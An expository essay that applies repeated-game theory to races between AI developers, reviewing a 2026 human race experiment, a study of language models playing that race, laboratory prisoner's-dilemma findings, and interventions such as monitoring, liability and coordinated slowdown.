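# Breaking cycles of unsafe behaviour in repeated AI races: transparency, commitment, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdown

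## How unsafe choices become reciprocal, and what an intervention can change

An AI race is a competition between AI developers, whether companies or states, in which each gains by reaching new capabilities before the others. A developer that spends three more months testing a model releases it three months later, and a rival that skips the tests may win customers and investors in the meantime. So when one developer cuts safety work to move faster, its rivals have a reason to do the same, and their cuts give the first developer a reason to cut again. Reciprocal unsafe behaviour means choosing the unsafe option because a rival has just chosen it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that participants in a laboratory game built to resemble such a race chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had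 just done so.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, now share this worry. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping. Heads of other American AI companies voiced support. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, identify one obstacle: a firm may expect its competitors to keep racing while it holds back.

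Five interventions might break the cycle: transparency, commitment, monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdown. They act on different parts of a developer's choice, and a little game theory is enough to distinguish those parts.

### The dilemma, played once and then repeatedly

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Here, two companies choose at the same time between safe development, the cooperative move, and unsafe development, the selfish one. The payoffs are the commonly used values 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first number in each cell is company A's payoff.

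| | B plays safe | B plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A plays safe | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A plays unsafe | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B plays safe, A gets 3 for playing safe and 5 for playing unsafe. If B plays unsafe, A gets 0 for playing safe and 1 for playing unsafe. A therefore gets more by playing unsafe whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both end up with 1, when they could have had 3 each by playing safe. Game theorists label the four payoffs T (the temptation, 5), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (the punishment, 1) and S (the sucker's payoff, 0). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry defines the game by their order, T > R > P > S.

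Repetition helps because a player can respond in the next round to what its rival does in this one. In theory, it does not help if both players know which round is the last. Both play unsafe in that round because no later response is possible. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they play unsafe there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument does not apply to an open-ended game because it has no known last round. Let δ be the weight that a player puts on the next round's payoff compared with this round's. It can reflect either the chance that there will be a next round or the player's impatience, and the mathematics is the same.

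Now suppose that B plays safe until A plays unsafe once, and from then on plays unsafe forever. If A stays safe it earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1−δ) in all. If A breaks ranks it earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Staying safe is at least as good when

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), that is, δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P) = 2/4 = 0.5.

A permanent threat is a blunt instrument. Tit-for-tat, the rule that won both of the computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, starts with the cooperative move and then copies the rival's last move. Against it A has a cheaper way to cheat: play unsafe once for 5, accept one round at 0 while B answers, and be back at 3 in the round after. The detour brings T−R = 2 now and costs R−S = 3 one round later, so tit-for-tat deters it only when

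δ ≥ (T−R)/(R−S) = 2/3, or about 0.67.

A could also play unsafe forever against tit-for-tat, but a δ of 0.5 is enough to deter that, so with these payoffs tit-for-tat needs the stricter threshold of 0.67. At δ = 0.6, the permanent threat deters unsafe play but tit-for-tat does not.

Clearing the threshold makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because two companies that always play unsafe are also in equilibrium, meaning neither gains by changing its behaviour alone.

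For a company, δ depends on whether it expects to race the same rival next round and on how much its owners care about later profit. A company that thinks one release will settle the race, or that will run out of money before the next one, has a low δ, and threats of future retaliation will not deter it. δ also depends on the length of a round, which is the time a rival needs to notice an unsafe move and respond. If a company values each quarter's profit at 90% of the previous quarter's, δ is 0.9 when rivals respond within one quarter. When they need four quarters, δ is 0.9⁴, or 0.66, which is just too low for tit-for-tat to work. At seven quarters it is 0.48, which is too low even for the threat of permanent retaliation.

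### How one mistake echoes

A company that follows tit-for-tat responds to an accidental unsafe move exactly as it would to a deliberate one. Suppose companies A and B both follow this rule, and A makes one unintended unsafe move in round 2, perhaps because a team forgot to run a test.

| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | 3, 3 |
| 2 | unsafe, by mistake | safe | 5, 0 |
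| 3 | safe, copying B | unsafe, copying A | 0, 5 |
| 4 | unsafe, copying B | safe, copying A | 5, 0 |
| 5 | safe, copying B | unsafe, copying A | 0, 5 |

If nothing interrupts it, this alternation goes on forever, and each company averages 2.5 a round instead of 3. The same pattern starts if A never slipped but B misread an ordinary release as a rushed one. A second slip can make things worse. If A errs again in round 5, both companies play unsafe at once and keep copying each other, earning 1 each per round, until another error breaks the pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the average payoff over a long game, with any steady error rate below one half, as a quarter of R+P+S+T. Here that is 2.25, the same as if both companies chose by tossing coins.

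B would often do better to let the slip pass than to retaliate. Retaliating gives B payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, compared with 3 every round for letting it pass. Letting it pass is worth more whenever δ exceeds 0.67, which is exactly the range in which tit-for-tat deters unsafe choices.

Generous tit-for-tat, a forgiving variant, shortens these echoes. It always answers a safe move with a safe one but lets some unsafe moves go unpunished. During an echo, only one company at a time has an unsafe move to answer, so both return to safe moves as soon as one forgives. But too much forgiveness makes cheating profitable. If B forgives with probability g, a single unsafe move gains A 2 at once and loses it 3 in the next round with probability 1−g. For a very patient A, with δ close to 1, cheating stays unprofitable as long as 3(1−g) ≥ 2, so g can be at most one third. (The encyclopedia gives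 25% for these payoffs, but the formula it quotes gives one third.) With g at one third, an echo ends after two retaliations on average. At δ = 0.8, B can safely forgive at most one unsafe move in six.

In a tournament where every move had a 10% chance of being altered, tit-for-tat finished sixth of 21 programs, behind a rule that retaliates only after two unsafe moves in a row. But forgiveness helps only while errors are fairly rare. When moves become close to random, the best reply is to stop cooperating.

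### What each intervention changes

Transparency lets rivals see more of what a developer is doing, such as how capable its unreleased models are or how fast it is moving. This doesn't change the payoffs in the first table, but rivals respond sooner, which raises δ, and misread each other less often, which prevents echoes. Fudenberg and Koh model the delay in responding: when a firm's internal capabilities stay hidden for a fixed time before release, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and pacing becomes harder to sustain. However, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts an earlier model by Armstrong and co-authors in which knowing too much about a rival's progress raises the chance of catastrophe, because the players skimp on safety. The effect of transparency therefore depends on what a developer publishes and how its rivals are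 inclined to react.

Commitment changes what a company loses by breaking a promise. If a company has pledged to stay safe and would lose 3 by going back on it, its payoff from playing unsafe against a safe rival drops from 5 to 2, below the 3 it gets for keeping its word. An unconditional pledge also cuts the payoff from playing unsafe against an unsafe rival, from 1 to −2, so the company does best to stay safe whatever its rival does. A pledge that lapses once a rival defects leaves that payoff at 1, so the company does best to match its rival. If the company can withdraw the pledge without penalty, the payoffs don't change.

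Monitoring changes the chance of being caught, because outsiders check what a developer does instead of relying on what it publishes. If a rival playing tit-for-tat learns of an unsafe move only with probability q, the expected loss from making that move falls to qδ(R−S). At δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat then deters unsafe moves only if q is at least 0.74. The same q multiplies any other penalty that depends on discovery, including the penalty for breaking a promise.

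Under liability, the developer pays for the harm that its unsafe work does to others. Expected damages reduce both payoffs from the unsafe move, the 5 and the 1, and once they exceed 2 the safe move is better whatever the rival does. This condition is hard to meet when harm is unlikely. If an unsafe move has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing harm, the damages have to exceed 200, which is forty times the most that the move can earn. A company with less than that to lose is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages it could cause and so is not fully deterred by them.

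Coordinated slowdown reduces the speed or the prize that a developer can gain from unsafe work. Under an agreed ceiling on pace, skipping a test gains less of a lead. If T falls from 5 to 4, both thresholds for δ drop to one third; if it falls below 3, the temptation is gone. Sharing the prize also lowers T. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) mention the Windfall Clause, a proposal to spread extraordinary AI profits more widely, but they leave open when such schemes reduce competitive pressure. Each party may be tempted to break an agreement to slow down, so the agreement depends on verification, which means using evidence rather than trust to check that each party keeps it.

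### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma at all

Everything so far assumes the payoff order 5, 3, 1, 0, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon make that comparison in the title of their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Others disagree. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), on a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, argues that the danger turns the race into a trust dilemma, a kind of coordination game. Each side prefers restraint if the other shows restraint, and prefers to race only if the other races. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) goes further and argues that racing is not in the racer's interest, because it is dangerous, its rewards may be smaller than people suppose, and it makes opponents more likely to race.

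Suppose that any unsafe development carries a 20% chance of a disaster that costs both companies 10, and that the old payoffs apply if no disaster occurs. Being unsafe alone then yields 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, mutual unsafe play yields −1.2, staying safe alone yields −2, and mutual safety still yields 3. This is a coordination game, and a company does best to stay safe if it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do so. With a disaster of this size, the dilemma becomes a coordination game at a risk of about 13%; a milder disaster would require a higher risk. Now suppose the second racer adds to the danger, so that the chance of disaster rises to 36% when both are unsafe. Mutual unsafe play then yields −2.96, which is worse than staying safe alone, so racing is a mistake whatever the rival does. Someone who calls the race a dilemma and someone who calls it self-defeating may disagree only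 about how likely disaster is, how bad it would be for the developer itself, and whether one more racer makes it likelier.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar division with a fuller model of two profit-seeking firms. Each firm sets its speed anywhere between a pause and a full sprint, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate g. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety knowledge can handle, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and this hazard does not fall as the gap widens. When the hazard is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint, or pacing, is not. When it is moderate, both are equilibria, and when it is high, only pacing is. Two firms whose capabilities are level with safety knowledge gain more from pacing forever than from racing forever only if the hazard is at least (1−g)(α−β), where α−β is the rate at which both firms' profits grow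 when they advance in step. Below that threshold, both firms prefer to race, so they face no dilemma, but the public bears the risk. Nobody has measured the hazard for real companies, so it is unknown which of these cases applies to them.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds" for races between states, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Three resemble the cases above: both race, both pause, or both want to pause but need assurance that the other will. In the fourth, the leader pauses and the laggard races on, hoping to overtake. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a mutual pause easier to sustain. The work is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Even so, the laggard's incentive to keep racing is a real difficulty for anyone who hopes that shared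 fear of catastrophe will be enough to stop a race.

Which intervention deserves priority depends on which game best describes the race. In a true dilemma, knowing that a rival is safe only makes cheating more attractive in the current round. The priority is then to reduce the temptation or make a response to cheating likely, through costly commitments, monitoring with consequences, liability, or a slowdown that shrinks the prize. In a coordination game, firms lack assurance that their rivals will be safe, so transparency and verification help most, and even a pledge that lapses when others defect is useful. If racing is bad for the racer whatever its rival does, good evidence about the danger should do much to prevent it. Where both firms prefer the race, assurance and voluntary pacts won't help, but liability can. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as a firm's loss, and note that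 pacing would be easier to support if firms also bore some of society's losses.

Two companies may also judge the risks and rewards of the same race differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which only one player prefers to defect whatever the other does. If the other player knows this, it expects defection and defects too. One company that still thinks the prize is worth the risk can therefore be enough to draw a more cautious rival back into the race.

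## The 2026 race experiment: people answered unsafe moves with unsafe moves

In an experiment released in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han paired strangers in a simplified AI race and paid them according to the outcome. Their game derives from a theoretical model that Han and other co-authors set out in *To regulate or not* (2019). In that model, companies that ignore safety are bound to win a short race, at a cost to society. But private and common interests conflict only under specific conditions, so regulation that doesn't account for them may not have the intended effect.

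### The rules and the baseline payoffs

Each participant ran an imaginary company and faced one competitor. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe choice took the company 1 step forward and an Unsafe choice took it 1.5 steps. Each choice also paid something at once, in units of an experimental currency:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Company plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
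| Company plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After each round, both players saw the other's move and each side's earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the expected length was nine rounds. The instructions mistakenly gave an average of ten, which the researchers noticed only when they analysed the data. The company that had progressed further won a prize of 100 units, or the two companies split it if they tied. Players received £2 for every 100 units, plus a flat £2 for taking part.

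At the end of the race, a winner that had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a risk cap of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Under the 60% cap, for example, a winner that had played Unsafe in a third of its rounds had a 20% chance of losing everything. Companies that tied ran the same risk, but a company that lost the race kept its round earnings however many Unsafe moves it had made. A setback did not harm the other company or anyone else.

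The round payoffs alone do not make a prisoner's dilemma. Unsafe pays more whatever the rival does, but two Unsafe companies earn 2 each per round while two Safe ones earn only 1. Game theorists call this order of payoffs Deadlock. Only the risk at the end gives the players a reason to hold back. The formulas that Fernández Domingos and Han publish give these totals for a company that makes the same choice throughout a race of the expected length:

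| Company's choice and rival's choice | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Always Unsafe against always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Always Safe against always Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

If both companies are Safe, each earns 1 in each of nine rounds plus half the prize, for a total of 59. Without setbacks, two Unsafe companies would earn 68 each, and a lone Unsafe company would earn 121.6. The table multiplies the last two amounts by the chance of avoiding a setback.

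At the 10% cap, the players face no dilemma because both do better by racing. Mutual restraint becomes the better joint outcome once the cap passes about 13%. At 60% and 90%, the choice between always playing Safe and always playing Unsafe is a coordination game, so each player does better by matching the other. At the 60% cap, matching a Safe rival gives a payoff of 59 rather than 48.6, and matching an Unsafe rival gives 27.2 rather than 5.4. At the 90% cap, the advantage of matching an Unsafe rival is very small (6.8 rather than 5.4).

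### What a single Unsafe move is worth

A player can also play Unsafe just once and stay Safe in every other round. The figures in this part are calculated from the published game and do not appear in the paper. In a race of exactly nine rounds, one Unsafe move against a rival that stays Safe puts a player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. That player earns 110.4 before accounting for risk, and its risk of a setback is only one ninth of the cap.

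| Outcome for the mover, nine rounds | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| One Unsafe move, never answered | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| One Unsafe move, copied once by the rival | 59.3 | 56.0 | 54.0 |

The first-move gain is how much more a player gets from one Unsafe move that the rival never answers than if both stay Safe. It falls from about 50 units to 44 and then 40 as the cap rises from 10% to 90%, a drop of only a fifth. Almost all of the gain comes from breaking the tie for the prize, since the move adds just 1.4 to the round earnings. Real companies are rarely so evenly matched that half a step decides the race, so the size of the gain is specific to this game.

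Now suppose the rival plays tit-for-tat. It copies the Unsafe move in the next round and catches up, and the two companies split the prize. The first mover's total falls to 56 at the 60% cap, less than the 59 it would have had by staying Safe, and to 54 at the 90% cap. At the 10% cap its total is 59.3, so a single copied move is not quite enough to deter it from playing Unsafe.

The rival in this race earns more by retaliating, so it has reason to do so even if it has no wish to punish. At the 60% cap, it finishes with 56 units if it copies the Unsafe move and 8.6 if it lets the move pass. It could also play Unsafe twice, which would put it half a step ahead and earn it about 97 if the first company then did nothing.

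Reciprocity therefore spreads Unsafe play, because each company protects its position by matching the other's Unsafe moves. It also deters the first Unsafe move, because a company that expects to be matched has little to gain by starting. If an intervention persuaded companies to stop retaliating, a company that played Unsafe first would keep the whole gain, so the intervention would also need to deter the first move in some other way.

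The deterrent can also fail from round five onwards, because the race may end before the rival can reply. If both players have been Safe for four rounds under the 60% cap and one plays Unsafe in the fifth, there is a 20% chance that the race stops there, leaving that player with an expected payoff of about 94. Otherwise the rival copies the move and the expected payoff is about 57. The average is about 64, compared with 59 for staying Safe. Even at the 90% cap, the expected payoff from the late Unsafe move is about 61.

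A company can also open with an Unsafe move and then copy its rival instead of returning to Safe. If the rival plays tit-for-tat, the two then take turns playing Unsafe. The opener is half a step ahead if the race stops after an odd number of rounds and level if it stops after an even number. Over all possible race lengths, it can expect about 62 units at the 60% cap, so copying does not deter this opening either. At the 90% cap it can expect only about 47, because it plays Unsafe in at least half the rounds and its risk builds up.

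### What the participants did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and 340 finished. Most of those who dropped out ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs and the 2,888 decisions they made after the first round.

People played Unsafe about as often under the 90% cap as under the 60% cap, with average rates of 56.4% and 55.8%. The researchers had expected more Safe play under the 90% cap. They had preregistered their main predictions, recording them publicly before collecting the data. At the 90% cap, a winner who played Unsafe at the average rate had about an even chance of losing everything.

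They also expected participants' choices to depend on their attitude to risk. Before the race, each participant picked one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe play.

The researchers added the 10% group after these first results, partly because many people had opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rival, which the original model had not predicted. Unsafe play in this group averaged 64.0%. (A figure caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the test statistics and summary table both show that the low-risk group was less safe.) The difference from each of the other groups is only just statistically significant by the usual standard. However, the researchers ran the groups one after another, between June 2024 and July 2025, and recruited them from different places. South Africans made up 67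 of the 97 people in the 10% group and only 24 of the 105 in the 60% group. The differences between groups are no longer significant in a regression that accounts for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. Lower risk may well have led to more Unsafe play, but the evidence is weak.

With both predictions unsupported, the researchers looked at what had happened in a race just before each choice. This part of the study is exploratory. Their regressions estimate how each circumstance relates to the odds of playing Unsafe, that is, the chance of an Unsafe move divided by the chance of a Safe one. The fullest versions give the following results, with the percentages calculated from the published coefficients:

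| Circumstance | Coefficient | Difference in the odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's last move was Unsafe | 0.61 to 0.64 | 83% to 90% higher |
| One step further ahead, after both played Safe | −0.24 to −0.30 | 21% to 26% lower |
| Own first move was Unsafe | 0.22 | 24% higher |

The association with the rival's last move is the clearest of the three, with p-values of 0.001 and 0.002. A person who had just played Safe, and who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of playing Unsafe next, would have about a 65% chance after seeing the rival play Unsafe. The association looks stronger among people who had just played Unsafe, though how much stronger is uncertain.

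The evidence that falling behind leads people to play Unsafe is weaker, although the paper's title puts it first. The coefficient for race position is significant in one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113), and it applies only when both players have just played Safe. Adding up the published terms gives a relationship close to zero when only the rival has just played Unsafe. After a player's own Unsafe move, the relationship reverses, and players who are ahead are somewhat more likely to play Unsafe again. One Unsafe move sets a rival back by only half a step, which by the table's largest estimate would raise the rival's odds of playing Unsafe by about 16%. The link with the first move is also only suggestive, as it falls just short of significance in the fullest regression.

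Even the finding on reciprocity depends partly on the method. In the preregistered regression, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient for the rival's last move drops to 0.28 (p = 0.057). This may understate the effect. The experiment matched strangers at random, so an unusually unsafe pair may have become so because its members reacted to each other. Adjusting for the pair's general level would then remove some of that reaction from the estimate. The two methods agree on the direction of the effect, but its size remains uncertain.

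The coefficients also don't show that one Unsafe move caused the next. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge this limit, noting that each choice depends on everything both players have done so far. Suppose Anna plays Unsafe in round three, Ben in round four and Anna again in round five. Anna's second Unsafe move may be a reply to Ben, or she may have intended to keep playing Unsafe all along and Ben may have been replying to her. An experimenter would have to control the rival's moves to separate these explanations. The regressions explain very little of the variation from one choice to the next. People answered Unsafe with Unsafe more often than by chance, but they were far from following tit-for-tat mechanically.

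Every participant had a rival and the same incentive to beat it, so the experiment cannot show how people would have played without competition. Its races were short and involved two companies, while real ones have many participants, public signals, regulators and reputations to protect. A setback harmed only the player who suffered it, so the results give little evidence of how people treat risks to others. The stakes were also small, with a first-move gain worth about a pound or less. Han received funding for the research from the Future of Life Institute, the campaigning organisation mentioned in the previous section.

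The experiment tested none of the five interventions. Fernández Domingos and Han propose them as extensions that might interrupt the exchange of Unsafe moves and protect companies that have fallen behind.

### Four simple rules for playing the race

To explain why reciprocal play might persist, the researchers built a model in which every player follows one of four rules:

- Always Safe plays Safe in every round.
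- Always Unsafe plays Unsafe in every round.
- Conditionally Safe plays tit-for-tat, so it starts Safe.
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

The model is evolutionary. Players in a population of 100 compare their payoffs and tend to adopt whichever rule earns more. If rule A earns f_A and rule B earns f_B, a player using B switches to A with probability

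1 / (1 + exp[−β(f_A − f_B)]).

The number β sets how strongly payoffs drive imitation. Players also occasionally switch rules at random, and the model calculates which rules are most common in the long run.

With a fairly high β of 2, Always Unsafe dominates at the 10% cap, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%. The researchers find the same order when they look for pairs of rules in equilibrium. Always Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three caps, because a player can open with Unsafe, collect the first-move gain and then return to Safe. Restraint that depends on the rival's behaviour can survive only when the risk is high.

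Conditionally Safe does well at the 90% cap partly because, under the game's rules, a player who finishes behind runs no risk of a setback. Against an always-Unsafe rival, it plays Safe in the first round and Unsafe from then on, so it finishes half a step behind and wins no prize. Calculations from the published game show that it keeps about 17 units, while an always-Unsafe player against the same rival would expect 6.8. Real developers cannot count on this protection, since a company that cuts safety work can have an accident even when it is in second place.

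The equilibrium between two Conditionally Safe players also depends on the short list of rules. None of the four stays Safe for four rounds and then plays Unsafe in the fifth. By the earlier arithmetic, doing so against a Conditionally Safe rival at the 90% cap would earn about 61 units, compared with 59 for staying Safe, so the equilibrium would not hold if players could choose that rule.

The model fits the participants' behaviour only when payoffs have little effect on which rules players adopt. With β = 2, a later reconstruction predicts Unsafe rates of 99.2%, 98.0% and 1.9% as the cap rises, while the observed rates were 64%, 56% and 56%. The fit is best at β = 0.01, where a player who sees another rule earning 50 units more adopts it with a probability of only 62%, compared with near certainty at β = 2. If all four rules were equally common, exactly half of all moves would be Unsafe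 at any cap, so a very noisy version of the model was always likely to come fairly close to the data. The model correctly predicted more Unsafe play in the 10% group, which the researchers added to test that prediction. But it offers little evidence that people actually follow reciprocal rules, so its main use is to show how such rules could persist.

### Language models in the same race

Testing each intervention on people would mean recruiting new groups of participants, which is slow. Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, could play thousands of races in the meantime. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues tried this in August 2026 in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Fernández Domingos and Han worked on both this paper and the first experiment, so it extends that experiment but isn't an independent check on it. The team did refit the human data and recovered almost exactly the published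 coefficients.

Before looking at the models' choices, they asked whether a model could follow the game. They put 685 test questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Work out the final result | 53.3% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37.0% |
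| Update the state after a move | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

The model could repeat the rules and still lose track of who was ahead. When the team replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, changing the background story shifted its choices by up to 34 percentage points if P stood for Safe, but not at all if Q did. The model failed a comprehension test on this version of the game, so the shifts are not evidence that it changed strategy.

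Pham and colleagues then compared seven other models with the human participants. Each model played both companies in its races. Over the first five rounds, humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano and 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models. The team did not give these seven models the comprehension test, so it is not known whether they understood the race better than Qwen did, though larger and newer models may well do so.

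GPT-5.4-nano came within two points of the human average, but its choices depended much less on the rival's last move. That move was by far the best predictor of what people did next, with 48% of the weight in a statistical model of their choices, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to people on this measure, at 51%, although it played Unsafe less than half as often as they did.

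Claude Opus 5 played Unsafe in nearly every round when the risk was low and almost never when it was high. Because it was on both sides of the race, its rival's moves also depended on the risk group, which gives the misleading impression that it too responded strongly to its rival. This policy suits the game, since two identical players earn more by racing at the 10% cap and by staying Safe at the 90% cap. But without a comprehension test, the result does not show that the model worked this out.

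People also varied far more than any single model. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening five rounds into eleven patterns of similar sequences, and human players appeared in all eleven. All the sequences from Claude Opus 5 fell into two patterns, and 95% of those from GPT-5-nano fell into three. We should expect some narrowness because each model's sample consisted of sixty copies of the same model, which is more like one person playing sixty times than sixty different people. Mixing several models would widen the range, but a researcher would need human data to decide how much of each to include.

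Other research is more encouraging about simulated participants. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) cites a replication effort in which language models reproduced about 75% of 156 experiments in psychology and management. The paper links such successes to tasks that specify the decision clearly and leave little ambiguity about how information bears on it. A race is more demanding than these tasks because each move changes the next situation.

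The evidence from games of strategy is less reassuring. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that language models cooperate more often than people do in variants of the prisoner's dilemma. It proposes that models can replace human subjects only where people stay close to the standard game-theoretic calculation. The literature summary in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that models often look human on average but become more deterministic as their capabilities improve. If that holds, more capable models may follow the rules of the race more accurately but resemble a varied group of people less.

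The largest obstacle to testing the five interventions with models may be how readily the models follow instructions. In people, the measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to Unsafe play. Pham and colleagues gave the models an attitude to risk by describing the company's executive in the prompt. Changing that description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A simulated intervention could therefore appear to work because its description sounds cautious, even if it would not change the choices of people who stand to gain by racing.

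## Repeated-game experiments on observation, talk and punishment

Economists have tested close versions of some of these interventions on people rather than language models, though in a simpler game than the race. For decades they have paid volunteers to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in university laboratories. Two strangers each choose to cooperate or defect, learn what happened and choose again. After every round, a computer ends the game with a fixed probability, so nobody knows which round will be the last. The probability of another round corresponds to δ, the weight on the next round's payoff. When a game ends, each player usually starts a new one with someone else.

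Experimenters have varied how often moves are carried out wrongly, how clearly players see each other's moves and whether they can talk. These variations are relevant to transparency, monitoring and commitment. But in the games described here, defecting does not build up a risk of losing everything, and nobody wins a prize for finishing ahead. The players are mostly students who earn perhaps $20 or $30.

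### When people cooperate at all

In theory, cooperation can be an equilibrium once δ passes a threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, checked whether people actually cooperate above it. They pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers, and looked at how many cooperated in the first round of a game:

| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
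|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51% | 49% | 53% |

Cooperation is more common above the threshold, but even with practice only about half of the players cooperate. The rate also varies widely above the threshold, with 86% cooperating in one set of games and very few in another.

Much of the spread comes from how much a player loses by being the only one to cooperate, which the threshold leaves out. With the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a δ of 0.6 is above the 0.5 at which a permanent threat can sustain cooperation. Suppose company A thinks B is equally likely to follow the permanent threat or to defect in every round. If A follows the threat, it earns 7.5 if B does too and 1.5 if B always defects. If A always defects, it earns 6.5 and 2.5 respectively. Both strategies average 4.5, so A has no reason to prefer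 either. If A thought B slightly less likely to follow the threat, A would defect, even though mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

More generally, when these are the only two strategies, A does better to cooperate only if it puts the chance that B is cooperative at or above

p* = (1−δ)(P−S) / [(R−P) − (1−δ)(T−2P+S)].

With the payoffs above, p* is 50% when δ is 0.6, 20% at 0.75 and 6% at 0.9. In the pooled data, 63% of players cooperated by the fifteenth game when p* was 50% or less, compared with 20% when it was higher. Cooperation became very common only where p* was small.

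An intervention can therefore help without reducing the temptation to cut safety. If a company that stays safe while its rival races earned 0.5 instead of 0, p* at a δ of 0.6 would fall from 50% to 33%, while the threshold for the permanent threat would not change. This is an argument for protecting companies that fall behind, as Fernández Domingos and Han propose.

Practice also matters, because experienced players respond more to the chance of another round. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that, for one set of payoffs, raising that chance from about 10% to about 90% would increase cooperation from 49% to 62% in a player's first game and from 20% to 81% in the fifteenth. Early experiments had found little effect of repetition, probably because their subjects played just one game under each set of conditions.

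The participants in the AI race experiment also played just one race, which may help explain why they chose Unsafe as often under the 90% cap as under the 60% cap. Arithmetic on the published race game gives a rough equivalent of p*. If the race lasts nine rounds and players can only play tit-for-tat or always play Unsafe, then at the 60% cap a player does better with tit-for-tat when they think their rival is at least 48% likely to play it too. At the 90% cap tit-for-tat is better whatever the rival does, and at the 10% cap it is always worse. Players with more practice might therefore have chosen Unsafe clearly less often at the 90% cap than at the 60% cap. But they might also have discovered the late Unsafe move, which slightly raises a player's payoff even at the 90% cap, so the effect of experience is hard to predict.

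Players' experience with one partner also affects how they treat the next. Those whose previous partner had opened by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to open the next game by cooperating themselves. If companies learn similarly, a developer that has just raced against one rival may be more likely to race against another.

### Forgiving a move that may have been a mistake

If two companies follow tit-for-tat, a single accident can lead to a long exchange of unsafe moves. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber studied such accidents in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), an experiment with 384 people at Harvard. Each game had a 7/8 chance of continuing after every round. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner between 3 and 8, depending on the group. In most groups, the computer sometimes reversed a player's chosen move. Players knew how often this happened and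 were told when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had been.

The groups with a benefit of 8 units show what the errors did:

| | No errors | 1 move in 16 reversed | 1 move in 8 reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation over all rounds | 78% | 82% | 59% |
| Kept cooperating after the partner's first defection | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| Returned to cooperation after punishing | 19% | 47% | 32% |

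People became more patient when a defection might have been an accident. Many wrote afterwards that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt the first time. At the lower error rate, this kept cooperation about as high as it was without errors, but at the higher rate cooperation still fell.

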